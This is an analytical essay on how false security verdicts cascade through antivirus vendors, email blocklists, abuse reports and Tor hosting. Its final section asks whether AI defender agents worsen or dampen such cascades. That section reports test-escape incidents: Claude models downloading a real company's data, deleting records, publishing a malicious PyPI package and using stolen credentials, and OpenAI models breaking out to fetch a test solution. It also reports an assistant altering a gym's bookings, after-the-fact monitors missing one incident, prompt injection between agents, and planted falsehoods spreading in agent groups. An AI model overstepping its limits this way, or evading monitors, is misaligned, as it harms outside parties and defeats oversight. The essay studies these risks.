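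The most direct recent evidence comes from Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They submitted harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors and used markers to trace where the programs and their associated internet domains went next. About two thirds of the submissions led to an analysis, but only 17 per cent of the vendors shared what they extracted. Four hubs did most of the redistribution. Some vendors also passed material around in a loop, so a file derived from the original program returned to a vendor that had already handled it.

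In one case the researchers could follow nearly the whole chain. A vendor analysed a test program, and within hours a second vendor received a file derived from it. Several days later the first vendor was analysing another file that had come back from the second. The program's domain appeared on a blocklist on the tenth day, and the domain's registrar suspended it on the eleventh, citing the blocklist. A series of automated and possibly human decisions at separate organisations had taken a harmless domain offline.

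That chain shows that a false warning can cross several organisations and end in real disruption. However, the programs were built to look malicious, and an average of about 27 engines flagged them. Galloway and colleagues could trace files and domains, but they could not tell which engines had copied a verdict. They warn that reshared verdicts can create an "illusion of consensus". They also found no significant relationship between the number of engines that flagged an address and whether anyone later blocked or suspended it. For the suspended domain, one influential blocklist seems to have mattered more than the number of engines that flagged it.

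### Whether copying becomes a cascade

The evidence for copying is good, but the evidence that the copying amplified itself is weak. All 14 companies in Kaspersky's test may have copied Kaspersky directly, in which case the error spread from a single source. If some of them acted only after several others had, each copy helped cause the next and the error spread as a cascade. The total after ten days would be the same either way. ESET mentions a product test that treated a file as malicious once four scanners had detected it, so some people in the industry did rely on counts. This makes a cascade plausible for some of the companies, but confirming it would require knowing when and why each company added its detection.

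Galloway and colleagues' results suggest that most vendors receive files and domains without passing them on. In the branching model, k would be near zero for these vendors and large for the four hubs, so an error's growth would depend heavily on whether it reached a hub. Verdicts may spread more easily, because an engine's detection appears on VirusTotal without its company having to forward anything. But VirusTotal had only 57 engines in Joyce and colleagues' data for May 2016, so at most 56 others could copy one engine's mistaken verdict on a file. The harm could still be very large, since Kaspersky alone had 400 million users in 2015 and a single false detection of a popular program might reach most of them.

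An error might also spread to new files. After Kaspersky's demonstration, at least two products reportedly flagged another harmless program built with the same tools and settings as the test files. ESET wondered whether a company had turned the false detections into a general rule. If so, the mistake could have affected any program built the same way, including programs no one had submitted to VirusTotal, and removing the original ten detections would not have corrected it.

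Corrections may spread too. In the year-long study, engines that changed a verdict from malicious to harmless often did so shortly after another engine had made the same change. Engines that had called the file harmless all along had little visible effect on the others. The timing doesn't prove copying either, but it suggests that a company that publicly withdraws a false detection may do more to get a file cleared than companies that never flagged it.

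## How blocklists and abuse reports come to harm innocent parties

When antivirus companies copy a wrong verdict, the error can spread to relatively few of them, because VirusTotal has only a few dozen engines. An error in an email blocklist can spread much further, because thousands of mail servers may follow the same list. Abuse reports reach fewer companies but can have a harsher effect, because they go to the company that hosts the suspected machine or registered its domain name, and that company can take it offline altogether.

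### The path of a blocklist entry

*HADES Attack*, a paper by Li, Lu and colleagues for the 2025 NDSS security conference, stud 29 blocklist operators and describes how they add and remove entries. Operators detect spam with decoy mailboxes that no real person uses, and some also filter customers' mail or accept data from partner organisations. When a sender meets an operator's criteria, which are often unpublished, the operator lists the sender's IP address or domain. If a receiving mail server refuses a message because of the entry, the sender gets a rejection notice that often names the list. Most operators remove entries automatically after a set period, and many let the owner ask for earlier removal.

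A blocklist entry usually names a machine, and many organisations may send mail through it. If one customer of a hosting company sends spam, the other customers' email can be blocked too. Some operators also list more addresses than their evidence covers. One of the 29, UCEPROTECT, lists whole networks. Lewis and Sergeant see nothing wrong with this if the operator discloses it, because some administrators may want such a strict list.

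Early removal can be difficult. Three of the operators charge for it, up to $500 in some cases, although Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines forbid such fees. Another, JustSpam, removes an address only if it is absent from 14 other popular lists. If one of those lists had the same rule about JustSpam, the owner of an address on both could not get it removed from either by asking. This would resemble the loop in which two blocklists keep renewing each other's entries, but Li and colleagues do not report any two lists with such rules.

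### Lists that named everyone

ORDB was a blocklist of open relays, which are mail servers that forward anyone's messages and are therefore useful to spammers. It closed on 18 December 2006. For the next 15 months it did not answer queries, and the servers that still queried it accepted mail as usual. *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) reported that on the morning of 25 March 2008, ORDB began to list every address. Any server that rejected mail from addresses listed by ORDB then rejected all mail.

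Some administrators did not know that the list was dead. In *Rejecting valid mail (including this mailing list)*, Vazquez-Abrams (2008) replied to one who had recently added it to a server's settings. The server was rejecting almost all mail, including messages from the mailing list where the administrator was asking for help.

Siles did not know why ORDB had changed its behaviour. According to *Help, we're listed on ORDB!*, a post on a site about blocklists, operators do this to get rid of leftover queries. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, reported that the new owner of some internet addresses had apparently tired of queries meant for another dead list, blackholes.us, and had begun answering all of them with "yes". More often, according to Word to the Wise's *List the world!*, a dead list starts answering this way by accident. Its domain expires, and a reseller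 sets up every possible address under it to show advertisements. Mail servers look up senders as addresses under that domain and treat any answer as a listing.

The ORDB error reached the mail servers that used the list but spread no further, because those servers did not report the senders they rejected to anyone else. It was also easy to recognise. A week later, when a network operator suspected that Hotmail was using ORDB, *Hotmail NOC Contact* (Ramasubramanian, 2008) pointed out that, if so, Hotmail's customers would be receiving no email at all. Administrators could fix the problem by deleting the list from their settings.

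A partial failure of a blocklist is harder to notice than a complete one. In October 2010 a fault at SORBS, a blocklist in active use at the time, made at least one organisation's servers block all mail from Google and Yahoo. In *SORBS.NET*, VandenBrink (2010) thought that the database was at fault and the listings were unintentional, and advised administrators to stop using SORBS until it recovered and, in the longer term, not to depend on a single list.

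Such failures hardly affected mail systems that use a listing only to raise a message's spam score. Suppose a filter rejects messages that reach 5 points, and a listing on a neglected blocklist adds half a point. When that blocklist starts listing every address, an ordinary message with 1 point rises to 1.5 and still arrives. Word to the Wise adds that filters had probably never given much weight to a list run carelessly enough to shut down this way. Scoring gives less protection when a trusted list fails, because if a listing added 4 points, the same message would reach 5 and bounce. Scoring can also hide the fault, because nobody notices a dead list that adds half a point to every message, and it may stay in the settings for years.

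RFC 6471 (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) gives guidance on avoiding these failures. An operator closing a list should give at least a month's warning, must never list the whole internet, and should keep the domain registered indefinitely. Administrators should test the lists they use. By convention, a working list of IP addresses includes the reserved address 127.0.0.2 and never includes 127.0.0.1. If a lookup finds 127.0.0.1, the list probably includes every address, and the server should stop consulting it. A program can run this check automatically with almost no overhead.

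The guidance also covers errors at lists that are still running. Entries should expire unless the reason for them still exists. A list that detects spam quickly can let entries expire sooner, because it will soon catch a sender that starts again. Lewis and Sergeant had found that some automated lists made more errors as the time since the last detection grew. Operators should answer removal requests within two days and must answer within seven. Many could safely remove an address on request, without asking questions. If a detection system malfunctions, the operator should be ready to delete every doubtful entry it produced. One popular list already did this and published an explanation each time.

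### How harmless servers ended up on 14 lists

Li and colleagues examined 190 million rejection notices that Coremail, a large Chinese email company, received over 15 months, and found 307,244 recipient domains that used blocklists. About 90 per cent of these domains used Spamhaus, and about 95 per cent each relied on only one list. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus.

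The number of domains is a minimum, since some servers reject mail without naming a list. The 95 per cent figure may be too high, because a server that checks three lists may name only the one that led to the rejection. Microsoft's outlook.com handled mail for about 60 per cent of the domains, so one company's choice of list probably decided what happened to mail for more than 180,000 of them.

The researchers then got their own harmless servers listed by 14 of the 29 operators. The first entry appeared within three minutes and the slowest within 24 hours. Most lasted between seven and 30 days after the researchers stopped, although SpamCop repeatedly removed and restored its entry over about three days. At Spamhaus, an entry that took three minutes to create lasted a week. These operators were vulnerable because they treated one kind of evidence as nearly conclusive, even though an outsider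 could manufacture it.

When the researchers sent mail from an address on Spamhaus's list to 15 popular email services, seven rejected more than 99 per cent of it. For ethical reasons the researchers did not try to get anyone else's server listed, so their tests do not show how much mail a large company would lose. A company with hundreds of outgoing servers might barely be affected by one entry, but about half of the popular domains in the study used fewer than 20.

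Well-known services can be blocklisted too. Li and colleagues monitored 50,987 outgoing servers of popular websites and email services for two months, and 77 per cent of them appeared on at least one blocklist. Spamhaus alone listed 17 per cent. Many of these listings may have been justified, because free email services do carry spam.

False evidence puts an innocent party on the blocklist (poisoning), and the servers that follow the list then reject that party's mail (fan-out). The chain normally stops there. The false entry is also self-sustaining for a limited time, because it stays on the list for days after the false evidence stops arriving.

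By the time the paper appeared, five of the 14 operators had responded to the researchers' warning. SPFBL promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike confirmed the problem but said defences would be costly, while GBUdb and SURBL acknowledged the potential harm but said it did not affect them much. Most email companies cannot build their own blocklist, but Li and colleagues suspect that operators have little incentive to act because they see themselves as suppliers of information and regard rejection as the email company's decision.

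Under the proposed changes, operators would gather more evidence before listing anyone. They would examine sample messages, compare reports from several detection points and verify the sender's identity. They would also keep longer lists of known legitimate servers and let wrongly listed owners get off the blocklist early. For shared machines, Li and colleagues suggest entries that combine an address with a domain, so that one customer's spam would not block the others. They also advise email companies to consult more than one source.

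### When a report takes a whole website offline

A blocklist entry sometimes leads to a more serious response, suspension of the domain, which disables its website and email. A registry is the organisation that runs a domain ending such as .online or .xyz, and it can suspend any domain under that ending. During one month in 2024, Li and colleagues found 7,019 newly registered domains on blocklists. Registries had suspended 398 of them, mostly under a few endings. They suspended more than half of the listed domains under 11 endings, but fewer than one in ten under the others. Radix, which runs .online, usually acted within about a day.

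Many of these domains were presumably malicious, and the study does not estimate how many were innocent. But a false listing can also lead to suspension, as it did for the harmless test domain that Galloway and colleagues lost. The owner may get little warning. Openprovider, a company that sells domains, says on its help page *Abuse investigation by registries* that registries sometimes suspend a domain without informing the company.

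In February 2026 a developer could not get a suspended .online domain restored. ryan87's post on a forum for domain owners, *Registries blocking domains on Google's Safe Browsing blacklist*, reproduces the message in which the registry Radix said it had suspended the domain because it was on Google's list of dangerous websites, and would restore it once Google removed the entry. But Google accepts appeals only from owners who have verified their domain, and ryan87 explains that verification requires the domain to work, so the developer could not appeal while the domain was suspended.

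This fault between two organisations sustains itself without further evidence against the website. Each organisation's rule is reasonable by itself, since a registry should not restore a dangerous website and Google should not discuss a website's security with a stranger. The loop ended after the developer complained publicly on the discussion site Hacker News. Google removed the entry within 40 minutes of the post, according to the developer's account, quoted in FeedBagel's *The Risks of Using .online Domains*. An owner whose post attracted no attention might have waited much longer.

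A single error in Google's list can also affect many people. Most major browsers appeared to follow the list, and a mistake about one part of a domain could make them warn visitors away from all of it. ryan87's 25-year-old family domain had been wrongly listed some months earlier, along with the domains of other people who ran the photo software Immich on their own servers.

An abuse report sent directly to a provider can have the same result without any blocklist. In December 2024 itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, went offline after BrandShield, a company whose software looks for misuse of brands, objected to one page on behalf of the toy company Funko. BrandShield sent reports of "fraud and phishing" to both the domain's registrar and the hosting provider, according to Gizmodo's *Indie Game Platform Itch.io Says Its Domain Was Nuked*. itch.io removed the page at once. It said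 in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* that the registrar's automated system had probably disabled the whole domain because nobody had read itch.io's reply.

If itch.io is right, automated systems at two companies turned a dispute about one page into the loss of an entire website. The chain stopped at the registrar because disabling the domain produced no new reports. Nobody accepted responsibility. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* reports that Funko and BrandShield blamed the registrar, while itch.io's founder blamed BrandShield.

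### The false complaints against Tor relays

Tor is an anonymity network that sends each user's traffic through several volunteer-run servers (relays). Its directory authorities are the servers that keep the list of available relays. On 20 October 2024 their operators began to receive complaints that these machines were scanning other networks (gus, *Defending the Tor network*, Tor Project, 2024). Relay operators soon received complaints too, about repeated failed attempts to log in to other people's machines, according to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024).

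Most of the accused relays were of a type that passes traffic only to other relays, so they had no reason to make such connections. The operator who started the discussion *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?* could not at first find any sign of the connections in the server's logs, but the server was receiving stray replies from machines all over the world. Somebody was sending traffic with the relays' addresses forged as the return addresses, which is possible wherever a network does not check them, so the relays received the replies and were blamed for the traffic.

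Automated security services assumed the return addresses were genuine and complained to the companies that hosted the relays. Many of the complaints came from one service, WatchDogCyberDefense. One complaint concerned only nine connection attempts over two days. Some hosts forwarded the complaints and asked for an explanation. Others suspended servers, in at least one case without notice. Some hosts also blocked the directory authorities, which could remove other relays in their data centres from Tor's list.

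The overall effect was small. gus reports that a few relays went offline temporarily and that Tor's users noticed nothing. Some individual operators fared worse. In the replies to *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, also by gus (2024), one participant counted about 20 servers offline at a single host. Ten belonged to one operator, who had recovered only two but suspected that the host might also have objected to so many very cheap servers on one account. gus gives no total, so "a few" is the best public figure.

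Relay operators compared their logs and, with help from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, traced the forged traffic to its origin and got it shut down on 7 November. Complaints about earlier traffic kept arriving while hosts worked through their backlogs. Some operators commented on gus's account that forged traffic was continuing and that another host had blocked a relay, but it is unclear whether the same attacker was responsible. The Tor Project gave operators an explanation to send to their hosts. WatchDogCyberDefense also began work on recognising forged addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*.

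The incident was a fan-out, in which one attacker caused many systems to send complaints. Suspending a relay did not generate complaints about other relays, so the chain generally stopped at the hosting companies. Hosts that asked questions before suspending a relay kept q low in the branching model. However, the suspensions were self-sustaining, because they could continue after the forged traffic stopped, until the operator persuaded the host to lift them.

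Unverified addresses are still very common in scanning data. GreyNoise's *Ghost Fleet* describes a week in which 242,666 new addresses, apparently in Hong Kong, seemed to be scanning the internet. Of these, 99.7 per cent never completed a connection, so GreyNoise could not verify that the traffic had come from them. A service that sent an abuse report about every address might have accused a very large number of uninvolved people.

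### When ordinary retries looked like an attack

Of these cases, the one closest to a feedback loop began without an attacker. 1st Amendment Encrypted Openness (1AEO) runs many Tor relays with neighbouring internet addresses. Several times in 2025, more than 100 of those addresses became unreachable together. Relays elsewhere kept trying to connect to them, which is normal behaviour for a relay. An automated system at the German hosting company Hetzner detected its customers' machines contacting long runs of unreachable addresses, as a machine also does when it scans a network for targets.

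Hetzner then emailed the customers. *Advisory* (2026), a warning sent to Tor's mailing list for relay operators, includes a statement from Hetzner that it blocks an address if the customer does not reply in time, but only after a manual check. In *Alleged Netscan Hetzner* (2025), one customer described losing an address for about ten hours on Christmas Day, when most of Hetzner's staff were on leave. The customer's other services ran on the same machine. Some of the suspicious traffic came from a file-sharing program, but most of it was connections to the 1AEO relays.

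Some operators responded by blocking the 1AEO relays. In *Hetzner Netscan False Positives*, a discussion opened by tor@appliedprivacy.net, one of them argued that the reports were not false, because the traffic was real and the underlying fault lay in 1AEO's network. Another, Ralph Seichter, thought Hetzner was only being cautious and urged operators not to block other relays.

This was a cascade of at least three steps. An outage caused retries, the retries caused accusations, and the accusations led operators to cut off relays that would work again once the outage was over. Those blocks could outlast the outage, because they stay in place until somebody removes them. But there is no sign that the cascade amplified itself. Blocking the 1AEO relays also stops the retries that set off the alarm, so it reduces new accusations. For the cascade to amplify itself, the blocks would have to make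 another large group of neighbouring addresses unreachable, and no operator reported that.

The *Advisory* warns that an outsider could also trigger the alarm deliberately and get a customer's server cut off if the customer did not reply. Hetzner was told of this in January 2026 and replied that dealing with the problem was the customer's responsibility. It did not answer a follow-up question about how customers should do so, and the warning was published on 1 March.

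Kujau (2026), who runs a small Tor relay at Hetzner, received an abuse report about roughly 500 connections over five minutes, and another report two weeks later. Worried that Hetzner might cancel the account, Kujau blocked two groups of relays to show the company that some action had been taken. Seichter replied that this was unnecessary. For more than a year, Seichter had answered every such report by checking that the addresses belonged to Tor and then explaining that the traffic was normal, and Hetzner had accepted the explanation each time. Kujau then decided that the blocks could probably be removed.

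## What changes when the defenders are AI agents

An AI agent could check an abuse report before acting on it, as Ralph Seichter did with Hetzner's. A playbook can do this only if its writer foresaw the case. But an agent could also believe a false report and write a convincing one for the next company. Agents may therefore make cascades less likely or more likely. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, mathematical models and official warnings.

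### What agents may do without approval

In March 2025 Microsoft introduced agents that sort phishing alerts, investigate data security problems and manage identities, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*. CrowdStrike, a large security company, has automated more of its incident response, but people still oversee critical decisions. Digital Watch considers it unsettled whether agents should patch software, disable accounts or quarantine machines by themselves. Banks and hospitals are especially wary, because a false positive could shut down an essential service. But at least one product on sale already acts to contain threats to Microsoft and Google accounts without asking anyone for approval.

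Governments recommend stricter limits. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to require a person's approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. Their examples include resetting systems, sending traffic out of the network and deleting critical records.

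They do not say where isolating a computer or blocking an account belongs. Organisations should instead rate each action by its likely impact and how easily they can reverse it. A one-hour block on an account is easy to lift, while a bad patch may be harder to undo. A report to another company is arguably harder still to undo, because the sender can withdraw it but cannot reverse what the recipient has already done in response. By this test, an outgoing report needs a person's approval more than many local blocks do.

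The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) kept to this position in a statement in July, even though it expected agents to become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy only as their confidence grows. Approval also depends on the quality of the information given to the person approving. OWASP, a community that develops security guidance, lists ten main risks of AI agents, one of which is that an agent's polished explanation will persuade a person to approve a harmful action.

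Even a permitted action can do harm if the agent's designers fail to account for some of its effects. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) studies defenders that learn by trial and error in a simulated network. These programs do not use language models, but their scoring is unusually explicit. The defender loses 1 point when it restores a machine, which interrupts the machine's service, and 10 points when the attacker disrupts one. All else being equal, restoring a machine improves the defender's expected score whenever it estimates more than a one-in-ten chance of preventing such a disruption, so up to nine in ten of its interruptions could be unnecessary. The simulation contains no other organisations, so the defender loses no points for harm to them.

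Mujtaba and colleagues found that they could change a defender's priorities during an attack, without retraining it, by mixing in a second set of preferences, such as keeping services available. The method worked on simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines. An operator could perhaps use it to make a defender more careful to avoid harming outsiders, but would first have to measure that harm.

### Test agents that entered real organisations

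Agents have already acted against organisations without permission. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents. In each one, a Claude model was taking a security test in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

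Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, assumed it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, one of them leaked credentials, and the model used those credentials to enter a security vendor's database.

These were misdirected actions that crossed organisational boundaries, but they were not cascades. Each run involved one model working alone, and Anthropic found no coordination with other agents. The PyPI package was a fan-out, whereas a cascade would have required the victims' own responses to harm someone else.

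The models had also been told to attack, and they ran without the released products' safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a defensive agent would make mistakes. But a defender, too, has to work out who owns a machine, and an agent deciding which supplier to block could easily confuse two companies with the same name.

The Australian Signals Directorate reports a similar incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, partly through a previously unknown software flaw, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers, to obtain the solution to their test. In a much smaller case that did not involve a security test, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal, according to an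 August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

### Reading text that outsiders write

Most older defenders read data in a fixed format, such as an IP address or a BGP attribute. An AI agent also reads emails, web pages and reports in ordinary language, and it may mistake a sentence in one of them for an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions where the agent will read them. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that harmful instructions can pass from one agent to another, and that communication between organisations gives attackers more places to start an attack. They argue that repairing agents one at a time cannot remove this risk.

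This matters for cascades because an agent also writes text. An agent that accepts a false report may summarise it, and the summary may mislead the next agent. Each harmful response could then supply the input for another, which a self-amplifying cascade requires. By contrast, a mail server that rejects a message because of a blocklist entry does not usually produce anything that would mislead another server.

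Anthropic found a limited example of one AI system's text misleading another. It tested whether monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions while the model is working, reliably caught the same behaviour.

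Attackers could already deceive older systems without free text. They forged return addresses, which led security services to accuse innocent Tor relays, and researchers got harmless servers onto 14 blocklists. Free text can also help defenders, because a report can explain why traffic that looks like an attack is normal, which a blocklist entry cannot do. The difference between AI agents and older systems is probably one of degree, in that agents can use more of the evidence and attackers have more ways to falsify it.

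The National AI Centre's advice for Australian organisations, *When AI agents interact*, recommends assuming that any agent connected to anonymous people or their agents might be attacked or manipulated, and limiting what it can reach inside the organisation. These limits would reduce the damage from a successful deception, but the agent could still send a false report to somebody else unless the organisation also limited what it could send out.

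### Many agents built on few models

Antivirus products that license the same engine can make the same mistake at the same moment. Defenders built on the same few AI models could do the same on a larger scale. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists shared blind spots among similar models as a risk. "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents," the institute's researcher Tiberio Caetano said, quoted in HRD's *New report warns of rising risks in multi-agent AI deployments*.

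Anthropic's incidents provide a small piece of evidence. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of one test all attacked the same real company. The runs shared a faulty test environment as well as a model, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat the problem mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. An example shows the paper's central idea. Suppose each of 1,000 organisations has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a supplier. If their errors are independent, about 10 organisations will block it, and more than 30 almost never will. If every error comes from one flaw in a shared model, then 99 times in 100 no organisation blocks the supplier, and once in 100 all 1,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases, but only the shared flaw has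 a realistic chance of cutting the supplier off completely.

Nagaraj and Lee measure this danger by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. In the example with the shared flaw, the worst 1 per cent of cases affect the whole group, however many organisations join it. They prove more generally that a shared model creates a minimum level of risk that adding agents does not reduce. They also derive a threshold for contagion between agents, which corresponds to R = 1 in the branching model. Dividing agents into separate groups can keep contagion below the threshold, but does not remove the risk from the shared model.

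Agents may also copy one another because they trust the majority. Nagaraj and Lee call the resulting increase in errors a social multiplier. As a simple example, suppose each agent would wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless addresses on its own evidence, and deference to others adds half of the group's average error rate. The average, x, then satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.5x, so it is 4 per cent, twice the rate without deference. If deference rises under stress, agents will tend to err together even without a shared fault. This might be especially likely during a large attack, when a partner's warning seems more credible than usual.

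These results are theorems, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring cannot substitute for preventing irreversible actions in advance, assuming, among other things, that review cannot intercept such actions. The result applies better to an agent that can delete records than to a defender whose mistakes people can undo, such as a temporary block. None of these results comes from observing real defenders. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real data as the central open problem.

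There is also some evidence that models from one company do not share every flaw to the same extent. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Another advantage of a common supplier is that it can correct a flaw for all its customers at once. The protection a quorum of agents would give depends largely on how often models from different companies make the same mistakes, which is a separate question.

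### Speed and variation

The six agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Agents are not especially fast compared with older automation, though. Spamhaus listed a harmless server within three minutes, and CenturyLink's faulty rule reached routers across its network almost instantly. The Claude runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, although breaking into a system is a much longer task than looking up an address.

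Speed matters more where an agent replaces a person. Some hosting companies asked Tor relay operators for an explanation before suspending anything. An agent might handle the same exchange in seconds and judge each complaint as carefully as a person would. But if it judged them badly, it could suspend many customers before anyone noticed a pattern.

Agents also behave less predictably than playbooks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently even when its instructions appear identical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same record, it continued the attack on most attempts. A defender that passes a test once may therefore fail when the test is repeated.

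Antivirus engines already showed some of this variation, sometimes giving different verdicts on consecutive days without any update. The variation could limit a cascade, because a false warning might mislead only some copies of a model. Simultaneous failure would then be less likely, even if the average error rate stayed the same. However, engineers would find errors harder to reproduce and correct.

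One way to reduce unpredictable behaviour is to give each agent less to do. Lazer and colleagues describe a proposal in which each agent handles a single stage of defence, such as detection or recovery. Each agent then has fewer actions to choose from and is easier to train. However, this design creates more handovers between agents, and an agent can pass on an error at each one.

### Whether agents correct one another

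The best reason to expect fewer cascades from AI agents is that they can check a warning before acting on it. Claude Opus 4.7 showed some of this ability. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, however, usually continued even when clearer evidence led it to acknowledge a greater possibility of harm, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

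Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the original model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing. This suggests that a fresh defender agent might judge a doubtful warning better than one that has spent hours pursuing it.

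In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors grow as language models pass answers along a chain. They ran 500 experiments across ten subjects, using chains of two or three agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into factual claims and scored how far reference facts supported them, partly using another language model. Scores ranged from 0, meaning no unsupported content, to 1.

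In the three-agent chains, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. On this measure, the agents corrected more errors than they added. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed some true statements along with the false ones, or replaced precise claims with vaguer ones that were harder to fault.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found almost the opposite in six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a single false claim and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output repeated the claim or relied on it. An agent that mentioned the claim only to reject it did not count. They compared several ways of connecting the agents and fitted a mathematical model to the results:

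| How the agents were connected | Chance of passing the claim on, per link and round (β) | Chance of dropping the claim, per round (δ) | Average share holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through one central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| In a layered chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| In layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| In a decentralised mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The δ values are the most important. They are all close to zero, which means that agents almost never abandoned the claim once they had adopted it. The mesh had by far the lowest chance of passing the claim on over any one link, but each agent could receive it from several others over several rounds, and nearly all eventually accepted it.

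Xie and colleagues derived a condition for early growth from the same model. A false claim tends to spread when

β × ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network's connections feed back into one another. If every agent reads the output of d others, ρ(A) is simply d. The condition is closely related to R in the branching model. An agent that drops a claim with probability δ in each round holds it for 1/δ rounds on average, so it causes about β × d/δ further adoptions while the claim is still rare. With the values for the mesh, an agent would hold the claim for about 40 rounds. Even if each agent read only one other, R would be 0.37 × 40, or almost 15.

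The final share can be high even if the spread did not amplify itself. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because no agent's output returns to an earlier agent, but a claim that enters at the top can still reach nearly every agent below. The damaged BGP attribute spread in a similar way, through routers that only relayed it. The mesh is better evidence of self-amplification because its agents could keep persuading one another.

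The two experiments seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues scored all the errors in an answer, including ones that the next agent could easily spot. Xie and colleagues tracked a single falsehood that they had chosen. An honest mistake in a security report may resemble the errors in the first experiment, while an attacker would probably plant a claim that is hard to check, as in the second. Agents could be good at correcting ordinary mistakes and still be easy to mislead with a planted claim.

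Xie and colleagues also tested a program that recorded where each claim came from and intervened when a doubtful one spread. It kept the planted error from taking hold in at least 89 per cent of runs, without changing how the agents were connected.

In both experiments, the agents were part of a single system and worked on a common task, and their designers expected them to use one another's output. Defenders at separate companies could usually check a warning against their own logs, which should lower q. They would also have less information about how the sender reached its conclusion. The published spread rates are therefore a poor guide to spread between organisations, and could be too high or too low.

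Stored information could make an error last longer in either setting. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents save unverified claims in shared memory or document collections and later use them as evidence. A false warning could then persist after its sender has withdrawn it and every agent has finished the original task. This would be a self-sustaining fault, like entries that two blocklists keep renewing for each other, but the copies might be worded differently and harder to find.

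### Where one organisation's control ends

When all the agents belong to one company, its staff can stop them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government in August, explain how this changes as agents deal with outsiders. They distinguish three settings according to who can set rules for the agents. Automated defenders can fall into any of them:

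| Setting | Who sets the rules | Example for automated defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | A company's own detection and response agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on common rules | Members of a group that exchanges warnings |
| Open environment | No central authority | A hosting company that receives abuse reports from strangers |

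A company in a federated group can disconnect its own agent but has to rely on the group's rules to stop anyone else's. In an open environment, it may not know who is acting on its reports. Reid and colleagues conclude that some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. Their framework is reasoned from existing research and consultation with industry, and it does not estimate how often such failures happen. It does fit the older cases well. Tor relay operators, for example, could correct their own settings but could not make a hosting company accept their explanation.

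Organisations may also spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this happens in their model, where organisations' agents can harm one another. Something similar already happens with email blocklists, where some operators are reluctant to pay for defences against false listings that mainly hurt other people.

Broader research on groups of AI agents has so far focused on identifying possible dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) categorises many of these risks and examines the conditions behind them. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov use imagined scenarios in electricity supply and social welfare to find risks that could affect a large part of society. They caution that such risks depend on the field, so a pattern of failure in one field may not occur in another.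 For the same reason, a threshold taken from finance or internet routing may not apply to security agents.

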